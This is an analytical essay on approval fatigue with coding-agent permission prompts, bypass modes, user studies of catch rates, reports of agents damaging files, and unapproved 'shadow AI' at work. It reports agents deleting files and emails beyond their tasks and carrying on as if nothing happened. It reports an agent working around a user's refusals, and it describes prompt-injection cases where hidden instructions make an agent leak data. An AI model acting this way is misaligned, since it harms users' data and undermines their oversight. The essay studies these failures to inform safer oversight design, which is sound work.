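A blocklist creates extra work only for people who choose a listed password, and Temoshok and colleagues require the system to tell them why it refused. They also warn that an overly long list would frustrate users and add little protection once the server limits guesses. A forced change after a compromise likewise affects only the users whose passwords were compromised, but the organisation has to find out about the compromise first. Nisenoff and colleagues guessed 5,915 passwords that users had created before the matching leak became public, and a check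 made only at creation would have missed all of them. An employer that drops routine expiry therefore needs to keep checking existing passwords.

In 2016, University College London instead let users keep stronger passwords for longer. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2018) found in *Stronger Password, Longer Lifetime* that users responded by choosing stronger passwords, and that the average password lifetime was still rising after 16 months. The full study, *The Rewards and Costs of Stronger Passwords in a University*, measured strength by Shannon entropy, which can overrate predictable passwords. Even so, users put in extra effort when it meant changing their passwords less often.

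Many organisations have been slow to follow NIST. Apthorpe and colleagues examined the published password policies of 135 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada and found that expiry and composition rules were still common. They also cite a 2023 study of three German companies by Gerlitz and others, which found that some organisations kept expiry after the federal security office had dropped it, because they still believed in it or because rules in industries such as finance required it.

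### What carries over to AI agents

Software can check that a password has changed, but not that the new one is hard to predict from the old one. Similarly, an agent's log shows that someone approved the commands, but not whether anyone read them. NIST faced the same problem with login approvals. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept a method in which users compare two codes and press a button, because people approve without comparing. Attackers had exploited this by sending requests until the user approved one to make them stop. Users must now transfer the code from one device to the other.

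An agent could similarly make the user type a database's name before the agent deletes it. Typing the name would show that the user had seen it, though not that deleting the database was a good idea. Typing takes more effort than clicking, so this check is better reserved for rare and serious actions.

When the university blocked similar passwords, many of its staff wrote the password down instead. Employers who close off one AI agent workaround at a time may likewise push users to another. Developers who can no longer switch prompts off, for example, may approve them without reading them.

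Zhang and colleagues' percentages do not apply to AI agents. An attacker can exploit the pattern in a predictable password, but an agent's accidental mistakes are not aimed at the prompts a user tends to skip. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads might target those prompts. But one careless approval can let an agent delete a folder immediately, while a weak password causes no loss until someone attacks it.

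Staff at the University of North Carolina also had no rival login system with looser rules for reaching their payroll records. Even those who changed their passwords as little as possible stayed within the university's system, so the university still had the hashes that Zhang and colleagues later analysed. A developer who is tired of an agent's prompts can switch to another agent and may leave the employer no comparable record.

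## Approving without reading and switching prompts off

A developer who stays with the approved agent can get past its permission prompts gradually. The developer reads each prompt at first, then approves familiar ones quickly, then adds allow rules that replace many of them, and eventually may start sessions in bypass mode. Vendors and researchers call the declining attention to repeated prompts "approval fatigue." It makes the later steps easier, because someone who no longer reads the prompts loses little by removing them.

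### How reading becomes habit

People respond less to things they encounter repeatedly, including security warnings, an effect called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which participants saw security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre fell significantly, and so did attention.

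Habituation, unlike an exhausted compliance budget, involves no decision to stop making an effort. A habituated developer may look at a prompt, click yes and believe they read it. The habit can also carry over between systems. Participants in one experiment remembered earlier warnings and applied them to other websites, so a developer who has dismissed browser warnings for years may already be habituated when a new agent shows its first prompt. Changing the appearance of warnings can counter the decline in attention. Attention also recovers after a period without warnings, but someone who answers prompts all day gets few such breaks.

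Repetition is probably not the only reason users approve risky actions. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of security notifications, notes that most quantitative research has found that people dismiss them too often. Some researchers blame habituation, while others think people misunderstand the warning or the system behind it. A user who can't interpret a shell command will miss the danger in it even on the first prompt.

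Companies that sell coding agents describe the same decline. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article for the coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI have said similar things. All three companies were introducing automated review at the time, so they had a commercial reason to stress the weakness of prompts.

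Users differ in how carefully they say they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70% said they paid close attention, which suggests that some people count a quick look as close attention. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people said they read prompts carefully.

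Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate doesn't measure how carefully they read them. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, of which users reject 39%, so users don't approve everything an agent shows them. But users can reject a plan over design or taste without thinking it dangerous, whereas a request to run the tests rarely gives anyone a reason to object. If two prompts in every hundred were dangerous, a user who judged all of them perfectly would approve 98%, so users could approve 97% whether they read the prompts carefully or not at all. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of 93%. The rise could mean that users have become less attentive, or that agents now propose fewer actions worth refusing.

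### From saved approvals to bypass mode

An approval given in a moment of impatience can become a lasting rule. According to Anthropic, "don't ask again" expires at the end of the session for file edits, but not for shell commands. A tired developer who clicks it for a shell command one afternoon still has the rule the next morning, and no later prompt gives them a reason to reconsider it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff in which "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do.

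Users take this option often, and many write broader rules by hand. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which are almost as permissive. If the 5% and 43% are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who writes a rule by hand writes one that allows almost anything. If they are percentages of the people who write rules, about a quarter of all active users have such a rule. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

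Broad rules are attractive because narrow ones often fail to stop the prompts. A rule for one Python script doesn't cover the next script the agent writes, but a rule for `python` covers them all. OpenAI advises users to allow specific commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, and warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" that its automated review protects.

The security company UpGuard (2026) also found, in 18,470 Claude Code settings files posted on GitHub, that developers had given the agent extensive rights to download material from the web and to read, write and delete files without asking. Such permissions are widespread, but these files can't be used to estimate how common they are among all users, because people who publish their settings may be less cautious than others.

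People grant broad permissions partly because of the options they are shown. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The researchers also tested a prototype that let people set limits, such as restricting the agent to one project folder or to emailing addresses at one company. Participants granted limited-scope permissions about 3.5 times as often with the prototype as with the ordinary design. Presumably many people who click "Always Allow" want fewer interruptions and would accept a narrower rule if it were equally easy to choose.

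Bypass mode turns off every permission prompt. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in it. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who turned off every prompt with people who may only have stopped the agent from asking about `npm test`.

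Codex users had even fewer options until April 2026. They had to choose between frequent approvals and full access, according to Trębacz and colleagues. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said bypassing permissions is appealing because an agent loses its speed advantage if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Starting in bypass mode can be reasonable in a disposable virtual machine with no valuable files or passwords, because an agent can do little lasting damage there. Some of the 25% of sessions presumably ran in such environments. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts when the agent ran in a sandbox.

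### Whether experienced users still supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable explanation of why people stop approving each action. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

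This is probably right about the quality of the work, but less convincing about safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found similar priorities. Of these, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

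Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time. Someone watching an agent can stop it from spending ten minutes on a bad design, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before they can interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start, so their behaviour may not show how a typical user changes with practice.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

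To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

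The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that automated review had allowed, so adding a tester as a second check would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could plausibly explain this fall, but not why testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were then, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%, so fatigue from long sessions accounts for little of the failure. Testers may have learned from other software to approve prompts without reading them, failed to recognise the commands as dangerous, or seen no reason to care about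 a codebase that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they could not lose any work by approving something harmful. A developer with months of work in the folder would probably look more carefully, although personal stakes don't guarantee attention. *Revisiting the Design Agenda* cites an experiment in which 53% of participants clicked through security warnings on an online banking site and entered their passwords.

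Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default. A clearly dangerous command may be easier for an automated reviewer to catch than the ambiguous cases in real work. In an earlier Anthropic test, automated review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had gone further than their users wanted. The company said then that automated review was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

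A reviewer can also achieve a high catch rate by blocking too much, and one that refused everything would score 100%. That doesn't seem to explain the automated reviewer's result, because in the same earlier tests it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for automated review was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. The rates across all sessions are also probably much lower, since these percentages cover only flagged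 sessions.

The tester study suggests that the earlier example of a hypothetical company was too optimistic. The company's users read half of their prompts and caught 80% of the harmful commands they read. If the testers also caught 80% of the harmful commands they read, their overall catch rate of 13.6% would mean that they properly read only about one prompt in six.

### Why people refused more often in other experiments

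People did far better in Yan's simulated day, in which 113 non-developers supervised an assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip. The 34 participants whose decision times appeared earlier were part of this group. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

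Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive ones. A second group decided only on the actions that the automated reviewer left to them, which included all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions and approved the rest, even though the reviewer had removed many of the harmless prompts.

A third group set rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to later prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

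When these participants got a prompt for an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Selection probably explains some of this difference, because people inclined to refuse could choose "never" and avoid the prompt. It doesn't explain the weaker protection overall, since the 40% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan could not test this. Participants reported similar levels of control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not reflect how well they were protected.

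The 20-percentage-point gap between standing rules and deciding on every action was statistically significant, but the smaller gap between standing rules and automated review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Several features of Yan's experiment made excessive actions easier to catch than the dangerous command in Anthropic's study. Nearly two in five requests were excessive, so participants had frequent reasons to refuse. Each request described its consequence in plain language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command. The instructions told Yan's participants that their job was to make decisions. They had no other work and finished after at most 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers were trying to complete a coding task, and some had already answered more than 50 prompts.

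The two studies also counted different things. A person may refuse a $25 lounge pass because they don't want to spend the money, which doesn't show that they would notice a destructive command. Some of the excessive actions may also have been welcome. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Leaving out that call raises the group's blocking rate from 59.6% to about 68%.

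An experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, helps separate some of these explanations. They showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests in one of four displays. With a conventional prompt containing a short description, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests, even though they had nothing else to do and half of the requests were unsafe.

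Many of these requests looked harmless. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a user could read the whole prompt and still have no reason to refuse.

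Adding the exact details of the action reduced approvals of unsafe requests to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced them to 33%. The best display connected the log entries to explain what the action would do, and volunteers using it approved 24%. With 20 people per display, the gap between these last two displays could be due to chance. The improvement over the conventional prompt is much larger, though volunteers also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 86% instead of 92%.

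| Study and display | Harmful or excessive requests | Reviewer's situation | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command | One per session | Busy with a coding task | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | Only reviewing | 45% |
| Yan, plain-language consequence | 7 of 18 | Only reviewing | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, connected explanation | 6 of 12 | Only reviewing | 76% |

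The experiments tested different people on different dangers, so the table can't show how much each feature contributed. Frequent unsafe requests and undivided attention probably explain much of the difference between Anthropic's testers and the other groups, and clearer information also helps. Everyday coding is more like Anthropic's study, because most requests are harmless, the user is busy, and the prompt usually shows a command. Catch rates in practice are therefore probably closer to 14% than to 60%, though people protecting their own files may do somewhat better than the testers.

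Better information also takes longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the best display. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take an hour and 50 minutes, compared with the 26 minutes estimated earlier from Yan's data. A developer might accept that much reading for a few serious actions, but not for every test run.

### Why repeated approval is not preference

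Researchers have proposed permission systems that learn from earlier decisions, so an agent stops asking about actions the user usually approves. Such a system might treat 50 approvals as evidence that the user wants the next similar action to run without a prompt. Salerno and colleagues argue in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, and should not by itself count as a preference.

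Their interviews give examples of each. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved without much thought when rushing. A third had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything, then tested the result and shipped it. All three would leave a record of approvals. Only the first might have been content for the agent to stop asking, and that person had never said so.

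Approvals also depend on circumstances that a log may not record. In the survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A system that learned from approvals in a sandbox could allow the same actions on a laptop that holds customer data.

Many people have firm limits even if they usually say yes, and these limits can't be inferred from hundreds of approvals for reading files. In the same survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never let it act as the computer's administrator.

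In Yan's data, participants sometimes approved actions that conflicted with their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching excessive action, and in 24 of them they approved it. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, while others may have clicked without remembering their earlier answer. A system that learned from these approvals could not distinguish between the two explanations.

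Repeated approval sometimes reflects a preference. A developer who has approved `npm test` 50 times almost certainly wants the tests to run, and a narrow allow rule is a good way to allow that. Some interviewees also became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with a particular agent. But it is a mistake to extend this evidence from harmless, familiar actions to rare and serious ones.

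Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action, and 64% often did so for at least one type. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among the others. Reading code and checking commands seem to be largely separate habits. Developers can think they are supervising an agent well because they check its code, while paying little attention to what it did along the way.

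Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because people who rely heavily on agents both hear more about incidents and approve more without checking, and the adjustment only partly accounts for that reliance. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that reading "horror stories" had made them more cautious.

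In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what an agent has changed in a file, were less likely to approve without checking several types of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely to use them. All the answers are self-reports from volunteers. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey too quickly, so the remaining respondents may be more conscientious than most developers.

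Refusals can be hard to interpret too. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests while debugging with Codex, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals and could not tell whether its new approach respected them. An agent may treat a refusal as a reason to try another method when the user wanted it to drop the idea altogether. People have even less reason to read requests if refusing one doesn't reliably stop what they object to.

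### Reports of lost and leaked files

Evidence of what happens when checks fail outside experiments comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. "YOLO", short for "you only live once", is a popular name for bypass mode. The paper, from the 2026 SOSP conference on operating systems, covers reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated how an attack could work, and 83 identified a weakness without showing any harm.

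Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts that gave users too little information to decide contributed to 31 reports. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The two groups overlap slightly, since a single report could have several causes. The model itself contributed to 168 reports, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to rename.

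Sandboxes that blocked too much or too little contributed to 41 reports. Some prevented ordinary work such as running tests, building projects or using a graphics processor. When a command failed inside the sandbox, many products offered to run it again outside, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off. Others still let the agent delete project files or leak passwords stored inside the sandbox.

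People also removed protections for one task and left them off. A Cursor user switched off file-deletion protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or changing files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory instead, because "~" is shorthand for that directory on the command line.

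Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, including 23% in which the affected data was completely lost. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but in about one case in six they noticed later or not at all. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These figures cover all 207 reports, so they don't show whether losses were worse when nobody had checked the command.

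The reports can't show how often agents damage files either. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, and almost nobody posts about a session in which nothing went wrong. The share of unrecoverable cases is therefore probably higher in the reports than in everyday use. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but these counts can't show which is safer without the number of people who used each product.

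Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 28% of the reports, and about 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. These similar percentages don't show that bypass mode is about as safe as answering prompts, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, include weaknesses that harmed nobody, and depend on users admitting that they switched the prompts off. A fair comparison would need the number of sessions and the amount of harm in each mode, for the same product and period. Anthropic's data on flagged sessions comes closest, but it compares manual approval with automated review and leaves out bypass mode.

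## Moving to unapproved AI tools

Employers usually have no log of workers' use of unapproved AI tools, so most of the evidence on this "shadow AI" comes from surveys. Their estimates of the share of workers who use such tools range from about a quarter to more than two thirds.

### What shadow IT research found

People used unapproved technology at work long before chatbots existed, and Canale and Soulis summarise the research on this. These workers were rarely malicious, and their motives were mostly practical. Departments needed tools faster than central IT could provide them, and cloud services made signing up easy.

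Managers tended not to know how much of this happened. A systematic review of 107 studies, cited by Canale and Soulis, concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT. The same may be true of AI. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that 90% of executives were confident their organisation could see which AI tools were in use. Another vendor's study of its own customers, also cited by Canale and Soulis, found that security teams saw only about a third of the AI in use. Both companies sell products that help employers find such tools, so they have a reason to stress the gap.

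Organisations sometimes kept shadow systems after discovering them. In one study of 27 such systems, organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest, managed by either IT or the department that used them. Some of these systems had evidently met a need that the official ones did not.

### What the surveys of shadow AI measured

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the main surveys and the source of the 44% figure quoted earlier. It surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries through representative online panels between November 2024 and January 2025, but its workplace findings come from about 32,000 workers. Of these workers, 44% had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policy, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

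Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* gives the highest figure, from an October 2025 survey of UK employees. The lowest comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells software and information to lawyers and accountants. Its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found that 34% of professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved, and Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) puts the share among government professionals at about 27%. Thomson Reuters' respondents worked in law, tax, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). The 27% therefore probably describes government lawyers, auditors and similar professionals, and may not hold for teachers or police officers.

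*Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. The survey covered office staff in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States who worked outside IT at companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
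| Gillespie and colleagues | About 32,000 workers in 47 countries | Had used AI in ways that broke employer policy | 44% |
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | Had ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work | 71% |
| Microsoft | The same employees | Used one every week | 51% |
| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 professionals in 62 countries | Use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% |
| Butler | Government professionals in that survey | Use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 27% |
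| Janke | 1,250 office staff at large companies | Had used AI at work while believing that policy did not permit it | 66% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the spread in survey figures comes from how the question is worded. Microsoft's figure falls from 71% for workers who have ever used an unapproved tool to 51% for those who do so every week. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar level for monthly use, at half of workers. Thomson Reuters also asked about current use, which helps explain why its figures are lower than Microsoft's 71%.

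The surveys also counted different behaviour. The 44% in the global study is only a rough measure of shadow AI. It can miss employees who use an unapproved chatbot at a company with no AI policy, because they break no rule, and it can include employees who break policy by pasting customer records into the approved chatbot. PagerDuty's survey depends on what employees believed the policy to be, and some may have been wrong.

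The meaning of these percentages also depends on whether they cover all workers or only those who use AI. Janke describes the 66% once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. If 80% of the sample had used AI, the second reading would mean that about 53% of the whole sample had broken what they took to be the rules. The global study's 44% is similarly unclear. The study found that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, so if the 44% covers only those people, it amounts to about 26% of all employees, which is roughly the level Butler gives for government.

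In PagerDuty's survey, rule-breaking also varied with employer size. The share of staff who had used AI when they believed it was against the rules rose to 72% at organisations with 1,500 or more employees. But 27% of staff at these organisations had put customer data into public AI tools, compared with 40% at smaller ones, so a workplace with more rule-breaking may leak less data.

Three of the four surveys come from companies with something to sell. Microsoft offers an approved alternative to the consumer tools in its survey, and the head of its UK business concluded that only "enterprise-grade AI" gives staff what they want with the security employers need. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the sponsor chose the questions and which answers to headline. This is less of a problem for the global study because a university team led its design and analysis, although the consultancy KPMG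 was a partner.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* describes a warning in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited the 71% figure. The agency took the figure from Microsoft's survey, so its warning is not independent evidence for it.

This evidence suggests that between a quarter and a half of office workers currently use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, and that more have tried one. Even this range relies on workers admitting that they use them.

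### Why people use unapproved tools

In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used these tools because they were used to them in their personal lives, and 28% said their company provided no approved option. It is unclear from the announcement whether these percentages cover all 2,003 employees or only the 71% who had used an unapproved tool. The share of those users who cited the lack of an approved option is 28% if the percentages cover only them, or 39% (28 divided by 71) if they cover everyone and only users gave reasons. Either way, most people who used unapproved tools did not cite this reason.

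An employee whose company never bought a chatbot is also in a different position from one whose company bought an agent and disabled half its functions. Neither of Microsoft's two reported reasons covers the second employee. Some of the people in the 71% would have used their favourite chatbot however few restrictions the approved one had. The surveys therefore don't measure the diversion rate, the share of tasks that move to a workaround because of a restriction.

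Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water infrastructure for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). Interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators described unapproved AI use as common, and one guessed that 80% or 90% of people did it. Staff wanted to save time on drafting and summarising, and they already had free tools on their phones. Official systems were often poor, with some databases dating from the 1980s. Approved tools could also be slow to arrive, because regulated companies plan their spending four or five years ahead.

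Restriction and delay contribute to unapproved use in these accounts. One participant said that if employers don't give people the tools, "they'll find a way to get the tools". But unapproved use also continued after employers provided an alternative, most often Microsoft's Copilot. Another participant said people were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived, and "the inertia of that has continued". This fits the 41% in Microsoft's survey who cited familiarity. Some staff also found that the approved tool lacked functions they wanted, so a tool that does less than the public one may not fully meet demand.

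Employees can end up using unapproved AI without changing tools. Participants described suppliers turning on AI features in software the organisation had already approved. A user may see a new button in a familiar program and have no reason to think security staff have never assessed it.

Managers' behaviour also influenced staff. Several of the Australian participants thought executives' enthusiasm for AI gave staff implicit permission to experiment, and one admitted using shadow AI to prepare a technical report. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. Employees who are told to use more AI, and see their managers doing so, may reasonably conclude that nobody takes the restrictions very seriously.

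People sometimes hide AI use for reasons that have little to do with rules. In the global study, more people had avoided revealing their use (61%) than had broken a policy (44%). If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 17% hid their use without admitting to a breach. PagerDuty's results suggest why. Among employees who used AI for work tasks, 33% said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% cited restrictive policies or fear of their colleagues' judgement. Approving a tool removes the policy restriction, but an employee who thinks the boss will see AI use as laziness may still hide it.

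Employers notice a good deal of shadow AI, however, if employees' own accounts are accurate. Among employees who had used AI outside company policy, 53% said they had received informal feedback and 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning.

### What changes when the tool is an agent

Suppose an employee wants a summary of last month's customer complaints, which are in their mailbox. If they paste the complaints into an unapproved chatbot, its provider receives that text. That may already be a serious leak, but the chatbot can't do anything to the mailbox. If they instead connect the mailbox to an unapproved agent, the agent can read messages unrelated to the complaints, and it may also be able to delete them or send new ones. The possible damage depends on what the employee has access to, which is usually far more than they would have chosen to paste.

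The best-known recent case is OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Chinese state bodies warned their staff about. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) describes it as a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can connect to messaging services including Slack, Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp. To use a work account, the agent needs a password or an access token, which is a stored code that lets a program log in without asking the user again.

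Such an agent is another place where a company's credentials can leak. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* found that OpenClaw stored secrets in plain text and left its login check off by default, so strangers could reach it over the internet. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* warns that the agent's persistent memory is likely to accumulate sensitive data. Sophos also warns that anyone who can send the agent a message effectively gains its permissions, because the agent may follow instructions hidden in an email. The sender doesn't have to log in or pass any second security check that the employee did.

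An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that OpenClaw started mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems do what people intend. An ordinary office worker who installs the same agent is unlikely to fare better than a specialist.

Removing an agent takes more than deleting one program. The removal tool in CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* looks for running processes, several kinds of installation, background services that can restart the agent, and settings folders in every user's home directory. Even thoroughly cleaning the computer doesn't cancel access tokens that someone has already copied. The employer has to revoke those in each service the agent used.

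### What agents leave behind

Agents also leave software behind after a task. An agent may write a script to fetch a report every morning, install the packages the script needs, and set up a connector to a company database. Many of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to tools, and those installed on a user's machine run with that user's permissions. Canale and Soulis count the scripts, packages and connectors as additional shadow IT. Some of them call a language model and could create further scripts without anyone asking.

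They describe the growth of this stock with a simple model:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X*ₜ + *ρA*ₜ

Here *X*ₜ is the number of unapproved scripts, connectors and other leftovers in month *t*, and *A*ₜ is the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each month, each of those employees adds *ρ* new items, and the organisation removes or abandons a share *δ* of the existing ones. A share *φ* of the items are themselves agents, and each creates *σ* more items a month. The total eventually levels off if *σφ* is smaller than *δ* and grows exponentially if it is larger.

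In one illustration, each agent user creates one item every two months, and existing items create new ones equal to 10% of the stock each month. If the organisation removes 15% of the stock a month, it settles at ten items per employee once everyone uses agents. If the organisation removes only 5%, the stock eventually grows by about 5% a month, doubling roughly every 14 months.

Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, and they know of no measurement of *σ*, so the exponential case is speculative. But even with *σ* at zero and the other values unchanged, the stock would settle at about three items per employee with 15% removal and ten with 5%. An organisation could accumulate thousands of unreviewed scripts just because agents make them easy to write.

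### How common unapproved agents are

The surveys above mostly covered AI tools in general, and much of the use they found was probably of chatbots. Evidence on agents is thinner. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, which would make these agents nearly as common as the unapproved tools in the Thomson Reuters survey. But a footnote attributes the figure to a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals. They were either describing their own behaviour or estimating what others did, so the result doesn't show how many ordinary employees use unsanctioned agents.

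Token Security (2026), which secures the accounts used by software and agents, found employees actively using Clawdbot at 22% of its customers in less than a week of analysis. This figure has the advantage of coming from observation instead of asking people. But it is a share of organisations rather than workers, so if 100 customers had 1,000 employees each, a few dozen users among 100,000 people could produce it. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory OpenClaw Exploitation Enterprise Networks* reports employees deploying hundreds of OpenClaw agents on corporate machines, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many machines Bitdefender monitors.

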